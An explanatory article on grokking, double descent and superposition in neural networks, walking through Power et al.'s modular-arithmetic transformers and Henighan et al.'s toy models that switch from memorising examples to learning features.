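# Grokking, Double Descent and the Features Neural Networks Learn

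## What are learned features, grokking and double descent?

Grokking and double descent are patterns in how a machine-learning model's performance on new data changes as the model trains or grows. In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly but keeps failing on new examples for a long time before it starts to answer them correctly. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as researchers enlarge the model, add data or train it for longer. Both patterns conflict with the older expectation that a model that fits its training data exactly will do poorly on new data.

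They also matter to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Some of the networks that show these patterns are small enough to analyse in detail, so researchers can investigate which properties of the data, or features, a network has learned to represent, and when it learned them.

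### Training, testing and overfitting

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The training algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for a set of examples, called the training set, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch. One such update of the weights is a step, and one full pass through the examples is an epoch. Researchers hold back a second set of examples, the test set, to estimate how well the network will do on new data. Some papers use a "validation set" for the same purpose. A network generalises if it does well on the test set.

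Accuracy is the share of examples that the network gets right, and error is the share it gets wrong. Loss is the continuous score that training reduces. When a network chooses among several answers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. With two possible answers, a network that gives the correct one a probability of 51% and a network that gives it 99% are equally accurate, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9. Test loss can therefore change a lot while test accuracy stays the same.

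Overfitting happens when a network fits chance patterns in its training set that do not recur in new data. In the extreme case, memorisation, the network stores the answers to individual examples, like a lookup table, and has no general rule to apply to new ones. Weight decay, a common remedy, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the training data keeps increasing its size.

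The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model becomes able to fit its training data exactly. A polynomial with ten free coefficients can pass through any ten points that have different horizontal positions, but one with nine will usually miss some of them, so the threshold for ten points is ten coefficients.

### Double descent

Statisticians long expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as models grow, because a model with too few parameters misses real structure in the data and one with too many fits noise. But many large neural networks reach zero training error and still predict well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, proposed that the U is only the first part of a longer curve, which they called double descent.

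Their clearest example uses 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The model has two layers. The first computes N fixed, random wave-like functions of the image, and only the second is trained. As N rose from small values, test error fell and then climbed to a peak at N = 10,000, the number of training images, where the model had no predictive ability. Beyond that point, the error dropped steeply to below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for two-layer networks in which both layers learn, and for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Researchers had reported the pattern in particular models since 1989, before it was called double descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it with a simple linear model and argues that it is not unique to neural networks.

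In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) extended the idea from model size to the whole training procedure. They defined a procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error, on average. Larger models and longer training both raise this number. They hypothesized that increasing effective complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may lower or raise test error when the two are roughly equal.

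Belkin and colleagues described the model-wise form of double descent. To test it on modern networks, Nakkiran and colleagues trained increasingly wide versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave 15% of the training images a wrong label. Test error peaked at around the width where training error first came close to zero.

Epoch-wise double descent occurs over the course of training, with the network's width held fixed. In a large enough network, test error falls, rises as training error nears zero, and then falls again. Medium-sized networks barely fit the data by the end of training. Their test error does not fall a second time, so it is better to stop training early.

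Double descent over dataset size is the least intuitive form, because more data can make a model worse. More examples usually lower test error, but fitting them takes a larger model, so the peak in test error moves towards larger models. A model that was past the peak can end up on it. In a German-to-English translation task, some transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) did worse after training on 18,000 samples than on 4,000.

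Nakkiran and colleagues saw double descent most strongly when some training labels were wrong. With correct labels, ResNets showed only a plateau in test error on CIFAR-10, but the same architecture produced a peak on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The effect often disappears if researchers stop training when test error is lowest. This is standard practice and one reason the curve went unnoticed for so long.

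### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) took the title of *Grokking* from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely. They trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic operations. In their best-known run, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

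In grokking, test accuracy stays near chance and then rises once, late in training, whereas in epoch-wise double descent the network does fairly well on new data early on, gets worse, and then recovers.

Test loss in the same run, measured on the same examples, followed a different curve. It rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then began what Power and colleagues call a second descent. Accuracy near chance has almost no room to fall, but loss can keep rising as long as the network assigns more and more probability to wrong answers. Whether a run counts as grokking or double descent can therefore depend partly on whether a researcher plots accuracy or loss.

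### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or a quantity computed from it, that a network represents. "Contains a dog" could be a feature in an image classifier, and "is written in French" could be one in a language model. Researchers have struggled to agree on a stricter definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input as a feature seemed too loose, because it admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that humans understand seemed too narrow, because a network might discover something in chemistry that nobody yet understands. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that this is slightly circular. Researchers still disagree, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability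 Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different objects that interpretability researchers now call features.

When a network processes an input, each neuron in a layer produces a number, its activation. A layer of 100 neurons produces 100 numbers, which together mark a point in a 100-dimensional space. Some neurons represent a single feature, such as those researchers have found in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues found that single-feature neurons are rare in large language models.

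Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, where a direction is a fixed mixture of neurons. A single neuron is a direction that runs along one axis. A well-known example of a direction comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language systems. The embedding of "king", minus that of "man", plus that of "woman", is close to that of "queen", as if one direction represented gender. In general, if two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

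One practical reason to expect networks to store features as directions is that each neuron first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a direction in one step. Recovering information stored in a more complicated form would take several layers. This hypothesis has a good deal of support, but it may not hold for every feature.

### Superposition and the pentagon

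A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than m features in that space by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a network small enough to draw on paper.

The input x is a list of five numbers, each of them one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must compress the five numbers into two and then restore them:

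h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and b, the bias, is a constant added to each output. Each of the five columns of W is an arrow in the plane that gives the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the features the experimenters marked as more important.

When the features are dense (rarely zero), the network keeps the two most important ones, with their arrows at right angles, and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it keeps all five, and their arrows point to the corners of a pentagon.

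This works because of the angles between the arrows. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only one feature is active, with value 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for each of the two far arrows. Elhage and colleagues call the unwanted outputs for the other four features interference. The ReLU removes the negative interference, a slightly negative bias reduces the positive interference, and slightly longer arrows make up for what the bias subtracts from the active feature's output.

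Errors arise when two features are active together. If the two are not neighbours, each comes out at only 0.19, while the absent feature between them comes out at 0.62. Sparsity makes it rare for features to be active together. With five independent features at 80% sparsity, two or more are active in about 26% of inputs, and at 90% sparsity, in about 8%. When features are sparse enough, the gain from storing an extra one outweighs the occasional mistake. Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, by dividing the squared length of its arrow by the sum of the squared projections of all the arrows onto its direction. In a regular pentagon, each feature has 1/2.5, or two-fifths, of a dimension.

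Larger spaces can fit far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of text. Unlike the features in the pentagon experiment, related words tend to occur together. Overlap can then help, because the presence of "December" adds to the evidence for "Christmas". The network placed related words in clusters and the months in a circle, particularly when its hidden layer was narrow or training included weight decay. Tidy polygons seem to form only when features are both sparse and unrelated.

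### Circuits, readouts, and lazy and rich training

A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve from several short edges. Circuits compute or use features, which are the things a network represents. The readout is the final linear layer, which turns the network's internal representation into its answer.

In lazy training, the network's internal features barely change from their random initial state, and the network improves mostly by adjusting how it combines them. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) links the difference to the size of the initial weights. When they are large, learning is confined to the readout, and when they are small, all the weights change substantially, though more slowly. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich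 Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) consider this two-way split too coarse because rich training covers several kinds of change, some of them harmful. For example, a network can lose an earlier skill while learning a new one.

Lazy training complicates inferring features from a test curve. Test error depends only on a network's answers, which can improve because the network has formed new features or because the readout makes better use of old ones. The digit experiment by Belkin and colleagues produced a full double descent with a first layer that did not learn. Grokking also occurs without a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*.

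In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, however, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) used limited data to train toy networks like the one with the pentagon. Test loss peaked just as the networks switched from storing individual training examples to storing features. How often does a change in test error in other networks also come with a change in what the network represents?

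## What did Power et al. find in small algorithmic tasks?

The long delay that Power and colleagues observed in small transformers depends on how much of the arithmetic table a network sees and how it is trained. Their plots of the trained weights showed mathematical structure that nobody had built into the symbols, which was the first hint that a network that groks has learned features of the task.

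### The tables and the network

A binary operation combines two elements to give a third, as addition does. Power and colleagues tried about a dozen, most of them in arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. For example, 90 + 10 = 3. In this arithmetic, a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Because 97 is prime, there is exactly one such number for every b except 0, so the full division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries.

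The other operations use S5, the group of all 120 permutations (reorderings) of five objects. The product of two permutations is the result of carrying out one after the other. The table of products has 14,400 entries.

The network reads each entry as an equation of five symbols, such as "a ÷ b = c", and only its prediction of the answer counts towards the loss. Every number and permutation has its own arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the symbols indicates that 12 comes after 11, or which objects a permutation moves, so the network can learn such facts only from how the symbols combine. Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku.

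For each run, they picked a random share of the table for training and tested the network on the rest. Their transformer had two layers, a width of 128 (the number of values representing each symbol), and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Half of the division table is 4,656 entries, so a network trained on half had more than 80 weights for every training example and could easily memorise them all.

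### The division run

The discovery was partly an accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and the network became accurate on unseen data as it kept training.

In the published example, the network was trained on half of the division table, and test accuracy took nearly a million steps to catch up with training accuracy. At 512 examples per step, the network needed about 110 passes through the training set to memorise it and about 110,000 to generalise.

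Power and colleagues chose the settings for this run to show how late generalisation can begin. They used Adam, a standard training algorithm, without weight decay and allowed a million steps, whereas most of their experiments used weight decay and stopped after 100,000. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a similar network on half of each table with weight decay. Test accuracy reached 90% on addition, subtraction and multiplication after only about 2,600 to 3,400 steps. When Xu added a third layer, cut the weight decay to a tenth and made each training step much smaller, grokking took about 570,000 steps. A delay of a million steps therefore results from particular settings and is not typical of modular arithmetic.

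Test loss in this run rose before its second descent, but Power and colleagues suspected that this was not the double descent that Belkin, Nakkiran and their colleagues had described. In some runs the second descent came tens of thousands of epochs after training loss became very small, and test accuracy never fell during that time.

Test loss does not always rise first. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10. For hundreds of epochs, test loss stayed near 2.3, the loss from guessing evenly among ten answers, and then it fell sharply. Training loss followed nearly the same path, so there was no long period in which the networks had memorised the training set but could not generalise. Ootani calls this grokking, but it lacks the long delay that made the division run surprising.

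### How much of the table the network needs

Training on less data usually makes a network less accurate, but in these tasks Power and colleagues found a range of dataset sizes over which the network still reached 100% test accuracy and took longer to get there. For products in S5, when the training set held around 25–30% of the table, 1% less data increased the median time to reach 99% test accuracy, over seven runs, by 40–50%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set shrank.

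The long delay was typical only near the smallest dataset from which the network could generalise within the step limit. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more closely together. For this reason, Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained on only 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Their networks generalised without the long delay when trained on more of the table.

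The delay also depends on the network's size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many widths on half of the division table for different primes. For primes such as 113, small networks generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, while larger ones memorised it first. For the primes 197 and 199, where half the table has over 19,000 entries, no width they tried produced a delay in all ten runs.

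Chance also affects whether and when a network generalises. Manir and Rupa trained the same two-layer network five times from different random starting points. Four runs generalised, with delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised when training stopped at 400,000 steps. Ootani found that changing the number of processor threads, which alters how the computer rounds its sums, switched 49 of 300 runs between success and failure, although the overall success rate barely changed. Power and colleagues ran most of their experiments three times, so small differences between their conditions may be due to chance.

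Power et al. also tested what happens when some of the training answers are wrong. They replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers taken at random from other equations. The network still reached 100% training accuracy, so it memorised the wrong answers. Up to about 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on how much data the network needed to generalise, which shows that a network can store many exceptions and still learn the rule. Larger numbers hindered generalisation significantly.

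### Weight decay and other changes to training

Power and colleagues compared nine ways of training on S5, each limited to 100,000 steps. Weight decay helped by far the most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Adding random noise during training also helped. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had to stay within about a tenfold range.

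Weight decay might help simply because small weights suit these tasks. To test this, Power and colleagues tried a version that pulled each weight towards its starting value instead of zero. This also helped, but less, so they concluded that small weights were only part of the reason. Later researchers have explained the delay, and weight decay's role in it, more fully.

Weight decay helps only up to a point. In Ootani's experiments, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero. Manir and Rupa likewise found that grokking occurred only within a narrow range of weight decay. Pulling the weights too strongly towards zero can stop a network from fitting even its training data.

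Power and colleagues suspected that noise helps by moving the network towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They trained networks on the S5 task until about half had generalised, then measured how sharply each one's loss rose when they changed its weights slightly. Networks in flatter regions tended to have higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 between sharpness and accuracy. This was a preliminary result on one task, and it does not show that flatness causes generalisation.

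### Operations that are easy, hard or never learned

Networks tended to need less data to learn operations that give the same answer in either order, such as x + y, than similar operations that don't, such as x − y. Power and colleagues thought this might be partly because a transformer can easily learn to ignore the order of its inputs.

Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data, and for this network they are nearly the same task. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one particular number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, so 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. Dividing means subtracting the exponents. Since the symbols are arbitrary, dividing nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as subtracting modulo 96 with different labels.

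The network never learned some operations. With x³ + xy² + y, it memorised the examples but failed to generalise, even when the training set held 95% of the table. Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, suggested that the learnable operations are those of the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), in which one function transforms x, another transforms y, and a third transforms the sum. Multiplication fits this form because it amounts to adding exponents.

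To test the rule, Doshi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on six operations of this form and on slightly altered versions that break it. Test accuracy was 100% on all six originals, but below 8% on five of the altered versions and 72% on the sixth. For example, subtracting x² from (2x + 3y)⁴ modulo 97 lowered test accuracy from 100% to 4%.

One operation that Power and colleagues' transformer learned does not fit this rule. It divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. Dividing by 1 leaves x unchanged, so if this operation had the proposed form, applying it with one value of y and then another would give the same result in either order. But dividing by 3 and then subtracting 2 gives a different result from subtracting 2 and then dividing by 3. The rule seems to describe many hard cases but not the exact limit of what networks can learn.

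Doshi and colleagues also set a network's weights by hand so that it solved several "unlearnable" operations with 100% accuracy. Suitable weights therefore exist, at least for a network that combines several smaller ones, as theirs did, but ordinary training did not produce them.

### What the weights looked like

The network's readout has a row of 128 weights for each possible answer. Each row is a direction in the space of the final layer's activations, and the further the activations extend in that direction, the higher the network scores that answer. Power and colleagues plotted these rows in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

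For modular addition, the plot had a circular structure. Lines joining each number to the one 8 higher formed a continuous path around it. Repeatedly adding 8 modulo 97 reaches every number before returning to the start, so the path was a number line with its ends joined.

In the plot for S5, the permutations clustered by coset. A subgroup is a set of permutations whose products all stay within the set, such as the 24 permutations that leave the fifth object in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. In this example, one coset contains all the permutations that put the fifth object first, and the five cosets cover all 120 permutations without overlap. The clusters were cosets of a subgroup with ten members, or of an equivalent subgroup with the objects relabelled.

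Power and colleagues saw such patterns in some of their networks, and more clearly in those trained with weight decay. Since the symbols are arbitrary, the network must have learned these relationships from the table. They are properties of the operation itself, so they are good candidates for generalising features, which are features that are useful on unseen examples.

But t-SNE plots are easy to misread. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) showed that the method can produce clumps from random data, draw a false circle or break a real loop into pieces. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that the same plot can come from data with strong clusters or with almost none. The size of the gaps between Power et al.'s clusters is therefore weak evidence. The clusters' agreement with the algebra is much stronger evidence,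 because random clumps would be unlikely to match cosets.

A plot of this kind also doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Networks that learn modular addition often use sines and cosines of their inputs, but the circle doesn't show how they combine these values. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two networks that both placed the numbers on circles but computed the sum differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues instead that the two methods are variants of one solution.

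Researchers have also disagreed about S5. Chughtai and colleagues studied simpler networks and inferred an algorithm that represents permutations as matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined the same kind of network and concluded that it multiplies permutations by tracking which cosets they belong to. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and used it to connect the two accounts. Their explanation was precise enough for them to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained.

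The absence of a circle does not show that a network has failed to generalise, because Ootani's networks did not arrange the digits in a clean circle even when they had learned modular addition. Power and colleagues published plots only of networks that generalise, so these could not show whether the structure formed as test accuracy rose or was already there while accuracy was near chance.

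## What did Henighan et al. find when toy models had little data?

Power and colleagues' plots did not show what a network stores while it is only memorising. Henighan and colleagues could see this directly in their toy networks. The networks represented individual examples in superposition when the training set was small, and features of the process that generated the examples when it was large.

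They trained a separate network for each size of training set. Their result therefore concerns double descent over dataset size, and not grokking.

Henighan and colleagues wanted to know how language models store the passages they can recite word for word. They thought superposition was more likely than one neuron per passage, which would use up neurons very quickly. Two memorised passages never occur at the same point in a text, so their directions can overlap without interfering.

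### The model and its data

The network has the same form as the one that produced the pentagon:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x now has 10,000 features. Each is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical example has about ten active features. Henighan and colleagues rescaled every example to length 1. In their main experiments, W compresses the input into two numbers, the hidden vector h = Wx, which can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, summed over the features and averaged over the examples. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.

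Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on unlimited data, where memorising any one example did not help. Henighan and colleagues instead fixed the number of training examples, T, so the network could lower its training loss by representing either the T examples or the 10,000 features. When T is small, the network has far fewer examples than features to fit into the plane.

A small training set also contains little information about the features. Five examples have about 50 active features in total, and nearly all of these occur only once. A feature that occurs once appears with about nine others, so nothing in the data distinguishes it from them.

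The team trained each network for 50,000 steps, using every example at every step and a weight decay of 0.01. Olah, one of the team, had predicted the outcome, but Henighan had to tune the training carefully to produce it. The team chose very sparse features because these gave the clearest effect. The experiment shows that a network can store examples this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

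### Polygons of examples and a pentagon of features

When the number of training examples, T, was small, the columns of W, which give the directions of the features, were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. Henighan and colleagues called the direction of each hidden vector a "single data point feature" because it represents one training example.

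The polygon works for much the same reason as the pentagon. Two random examples have about a 99% chance of sharing no active features, in which case they are at right angles in the 10,000-dimensional input space. Suppose all T examples are at right angles to each other and W sends each one to its own corner, at distance r from the centre. When the network receives one example, WᵀWx is a mixture of all of them. The correct example has strength r², and any other has strength r² cos θ, where θ is the angle between its corner and the correct example's corner.

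With five or more examples, the strongest interference comes from the neighbouring corners, at an angle of 360°/T. Suitable negative biases cancel it exactly. They also make the outputs for more distant examples negative, and the ReLU sets these to zero. The correct example is left with strength r²(1 − cos(360°/T)). The reconstruction is perfect if this equals 1, so:

r² = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/T))

This formula sets no limit on T, and Henighan and colleagues note that the network could memorise any number of such examples if it had unlimited numerical precision. But the arrows must get longer as examples are added, from 1.2 for five examples to 6.8 for 30 and 22.5 for 100, while weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero. In the trained networks, the arrows were longest at around 30 examples. The scheme also needs examples of equal length, because the network uses the same W to compress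 and restore them, so the team rescaled the examples.

In some runs with little data, the examples seemed to lie on two circles of different sizes, which training had failed to merge, instead of forming the polygon.

With many examples, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon instead, and the network largely ignored the rest. The hidden vectors also formed a pentagon, because an example rarely contained more than one of the five features.

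These features are real parts of the process that generates the data, but they make up only 0.05% of the squared length of an average input. A network that output only zeros would have a loss of 1, and reconstructing all five features perfectly would lower it to 0.9995. In two dimensions, a network that "generalises" therefore still reconstructs almost nothing of a new example. We can learn much more from the experiment about what the network represents than about good performance.

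### The dimensionality of an example

Elhage and colleagues had measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Henighan and colleagues applied the same measure to training examples:

D(Xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the hidden vector of example i, and ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The sum runs over all the training examples, including i.

In a regular polygon with T corners at distance r from the center, the numerator is r². Each term in the denominator is r² cos² θ, where θ is the angle between corner i and corner j. Since cos² θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ, the denominator is r²T/2 plus a sum of cosines that is zero when T is at least 3. The dimensionality is therefore r² / (r²T/2) = 2/T. With five examples, each has 2/5 of a dimension, and with 100, each has 1/50.

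When the training set was small, the dimensionality of each training example was close to 2/T, and every feature had low dimensionality. When the training set was large, five features had much higher dimensionality than the rest, and the examples had low dimensionality. The dimensionality of those five features was noticeably below 2/5, probably because the other 9,995 features still had short arrows that together took up some of the space.

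Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite a result of Scherlis and colleagues (2022) that the features' dimensionalities cannot add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions. The same limit holds for examples, because their formula has the same form. In the polygon, the examples' dimensionalities add up to T × 2/T = 2, so the memorised examples fully use both hidden dimensions. Shi and colleagues also point out that dimensionality is a purely geometric measure. It does not show that a network can recover what it has stored, or that the network's output depends on the stored information.

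### Where test loss rises

For each dataset size, Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different random examples and averaged their test losses. The average rose at sizes between those where networks memorised examples and those where they learned features, but it peaked at only about 1.01, slightly worse than always outputting zero.

A two-dimensional network is hard to train, so the team also varied the number of hidden dimensions together with T. The resulting map had regions where more data raised the test loss and regions where a larger network raised it. Networks with more than three hidden dimensions trained more consistently and still showed double descent.

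In networks with four hidden dimensions, less weight decay made the bump larger, and raising weight decay to 1.0 removed it. Longer training also made the bump larger. Both results agree with earlier work on double descent.

Nakkiran and colleagues had seen double descent most clearly when some training labels were wrong. The toy models have no wrong labels, because the correct output is the input itself. Henighan and colleagues argue that compression plays the role of label noise. No network can compress 10,000 features into two numbers and recover them all, so some error always remains.

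ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, a tutorial on linear regression, explains why leftover error of any kind can be enough. Let E be the errors that even the best possible linear rule makes on the training examples. When a model is fitted to those examples, its error on a new input x includes the term

Σᵣ (1/σᵣ)(x · vᵣ)(uᵣ · E)

The vᵣ are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, and σᵣ measures how much the training inputs vary along each one. uᵣ · E measures how much the leftover errors line up with that variation. If the training inputs hardly vary in some direction, σᵣ is small and 1/σᵣ is large, so the model turns a small leftover error into a large error in its weights. It then makes very bad predictions for new inputs that extend far in that direction.

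The smallest σᵣ tends to be lowest near the interpolation threshold, which is why test error peaks there. In experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic one, removing any of the three factors shrank or eliminated the peak. The formula does not require E to be random, so it shows how a task without noise can produce a bump in test error. It does not predict the size or position of the toy network's bump, because that network is not linear.

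### Two replications

Henighan and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment, and published two replications with the paper. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the two-dimensional experiment and found the same polygons, the same pentagon and a messy range between them. The numbers differed considerably:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Messy range begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
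| Generalising features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences. Henighan and colleagues suspected that some training setting differed, and said they cared more about whether the transition exists than where it occurs. That is reasonable for the two extremes, which look alike in both sets of networks. But we can learn little from the height of the bump, since a loss of 5,000 is a severe failure and a loss of 1.01 is a slight one.

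Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, used 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time. Each example still had about ten active features, but each feature appeared ten times as often. Double descent appeared again, with training sets a tenth of the size. Hobbhahn also found it with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the two layers, so it does not depend on the original network's exact form.

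### How often a network must see a feature

Jermyn then asked what determines the dataset size at which generalising features appear. One of two possibilities Henighan and colleagues had suggested was that the network might run out of room for examples, for instance because weight decay limits the length of its vectors. If so, stronger weight decay should make the features appear at smaller dataset sizes. Jermyn varied the weight decay, but the features still appeared at the same dataset size.

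The other possibility was that each feature must occur several times, alongside different features, before the network can distinguish it from the features it occurs with. The switch should then depend on the expected number of times a feature occurs, which is T multiplied by its frequency. Jermyn trained networks on features of very different frequencies, and generalising features appeared once each feature had occurred roughly ten times.

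A feature with a frequency of 0.001 occurs ten times in 10 / 0.001 = 10,000 examples. The switches in the table, at 5,000 and 20,000 examples, correspond to 5 and 20 occurrences, so ten is a rough figure. The rule also explains Hobbhahn's result, since features ten times as common need a tenth of the examples. It fitted less well for networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn doubted that it was the whole explanation.

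### Repeated examples

Real datasets often contain duplicates, so Jermyn tested their effect by repeating some examples in training sets large enough for networks to learn generalising features. Two or three copies had no effect. In one network with 30,000 training examples, five copies of a single example were enough for the network to give that example its own direction, which replaced one of the five generalising features at the corners of a pentagon. When Jermyn repeated more than five examples, five of them replaced all the generalising features.

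A rough calculation explains the threshold. Suppose there are T training examples and N features, each present in a fraction f of the examples. Learning one feature helps with the T × f examples that contain it. Memorising an example that occurs R times restores its N × f active features each time, for a total benefit of R × N × f. Memorising the example is therefore worth more than learning a feature when R is greater than T/N.

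With T = 30,000 and N = 10,000, storing a feature and storing a repeated example lower the training loss equally when the example has three copies, because each feature occurs 30 times and the three copies also contain 30 active features. Five copies contain 50, so storing the example lowers the loss more. In larger training sets the boundary was close to R = 0.4 T/N, while in smaller ones it took more than T/N copies. The results were noisy but agree with the calculation that a network with limited room keeps whatever lowers its training loss most.

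These networks contain both kinds of feature at once, and they are the simplest case in which to ask how the two coexist. The same question arises for networks trained on arithmetic and for language models, whose training data often contains duplicated text.

### What the 2023 revision changed

The messy range between memorising and generalising worried the team. The hidden vectors there did not look like any arrangement of features as directions, so they might have been a counterexample to the hypothesis behind most of the team's work. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan returned to the problem six months later in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of short notes that the team asked readers to treat as preliminary.

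Henighan et al. retrained the two-dimensional networks with a range of learning rates and concluded that the results were messy partly because the original training had failed to find better arrangements of the weights. They expect this problem to be much rarer in networks with more hidden dimensions.

In the better-trained networks, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and learning features fit the training set better beyond that. At that point each feature has occurred about 500 times, rather than the ten in Jermyn's rule. The rule therefore describes how much data the original training procedure needed to reach generalising features, which is less than the amount at which those features become the better fit.

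If that is right, the original networks learned generalising features at 10,000 examples partly because their training was imperfect. Consistent with this, some networks with 10,000 examples in Jermyn's earlier experiments briefly learned generalising features but had lost them by the end of training.

What the networks memorise also changes with the size of the dataset. Up to about 1,000 examples, the network can treat each one separately because most pairs have no features in common. But overlaps build up gradually, and in a set of 1,000 each example already shares a feature with about ten others. Above that size, the network can't memorise every example exactly, and it groups examples that share features and memorises the groups. The team called these groups clusters and found that their members were arranged in "triangles", but did not explain this.

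Clusters blur the distinction between data-point features and generalising features. If a direction represents a group of examples that share a feature, it should also respond to new examples with that feature. There seem to be many intermediate cases between storing one example and storing one feature.

A similar intermediate stage occurs in networks that generate images. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that as the training set grows, memorised outputs become rarer and outputs that generalise become more common. During this transition, "spurious patterns" become more common and then rarer. In the theory of associative memory, where the term comes from, a spurious pattern is one that a network settles into although nobody stored it. Larger models made the transition at larger dataset sizes. The spurious patterns may be related to the clusters, but nobody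 has shown that they have the same cause.

*Double Descent Demystified* calls the distinction between the two kinds of feature incorrect for a different reason. When a linear model has more parameters than training examples, its prediction can be written as a weighted sum of the similarities between the new input and each training example. Such a model works entirely with training examples, yet it can still predict well.

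The objection is sound in general, but it is weaker for the toy network. There, a new example shares no active features with about 99% of the training examples, so its similarity to them provides almost no information. In data where examples resemble one another more, a direction that represents one example could help the network handle similar ones.

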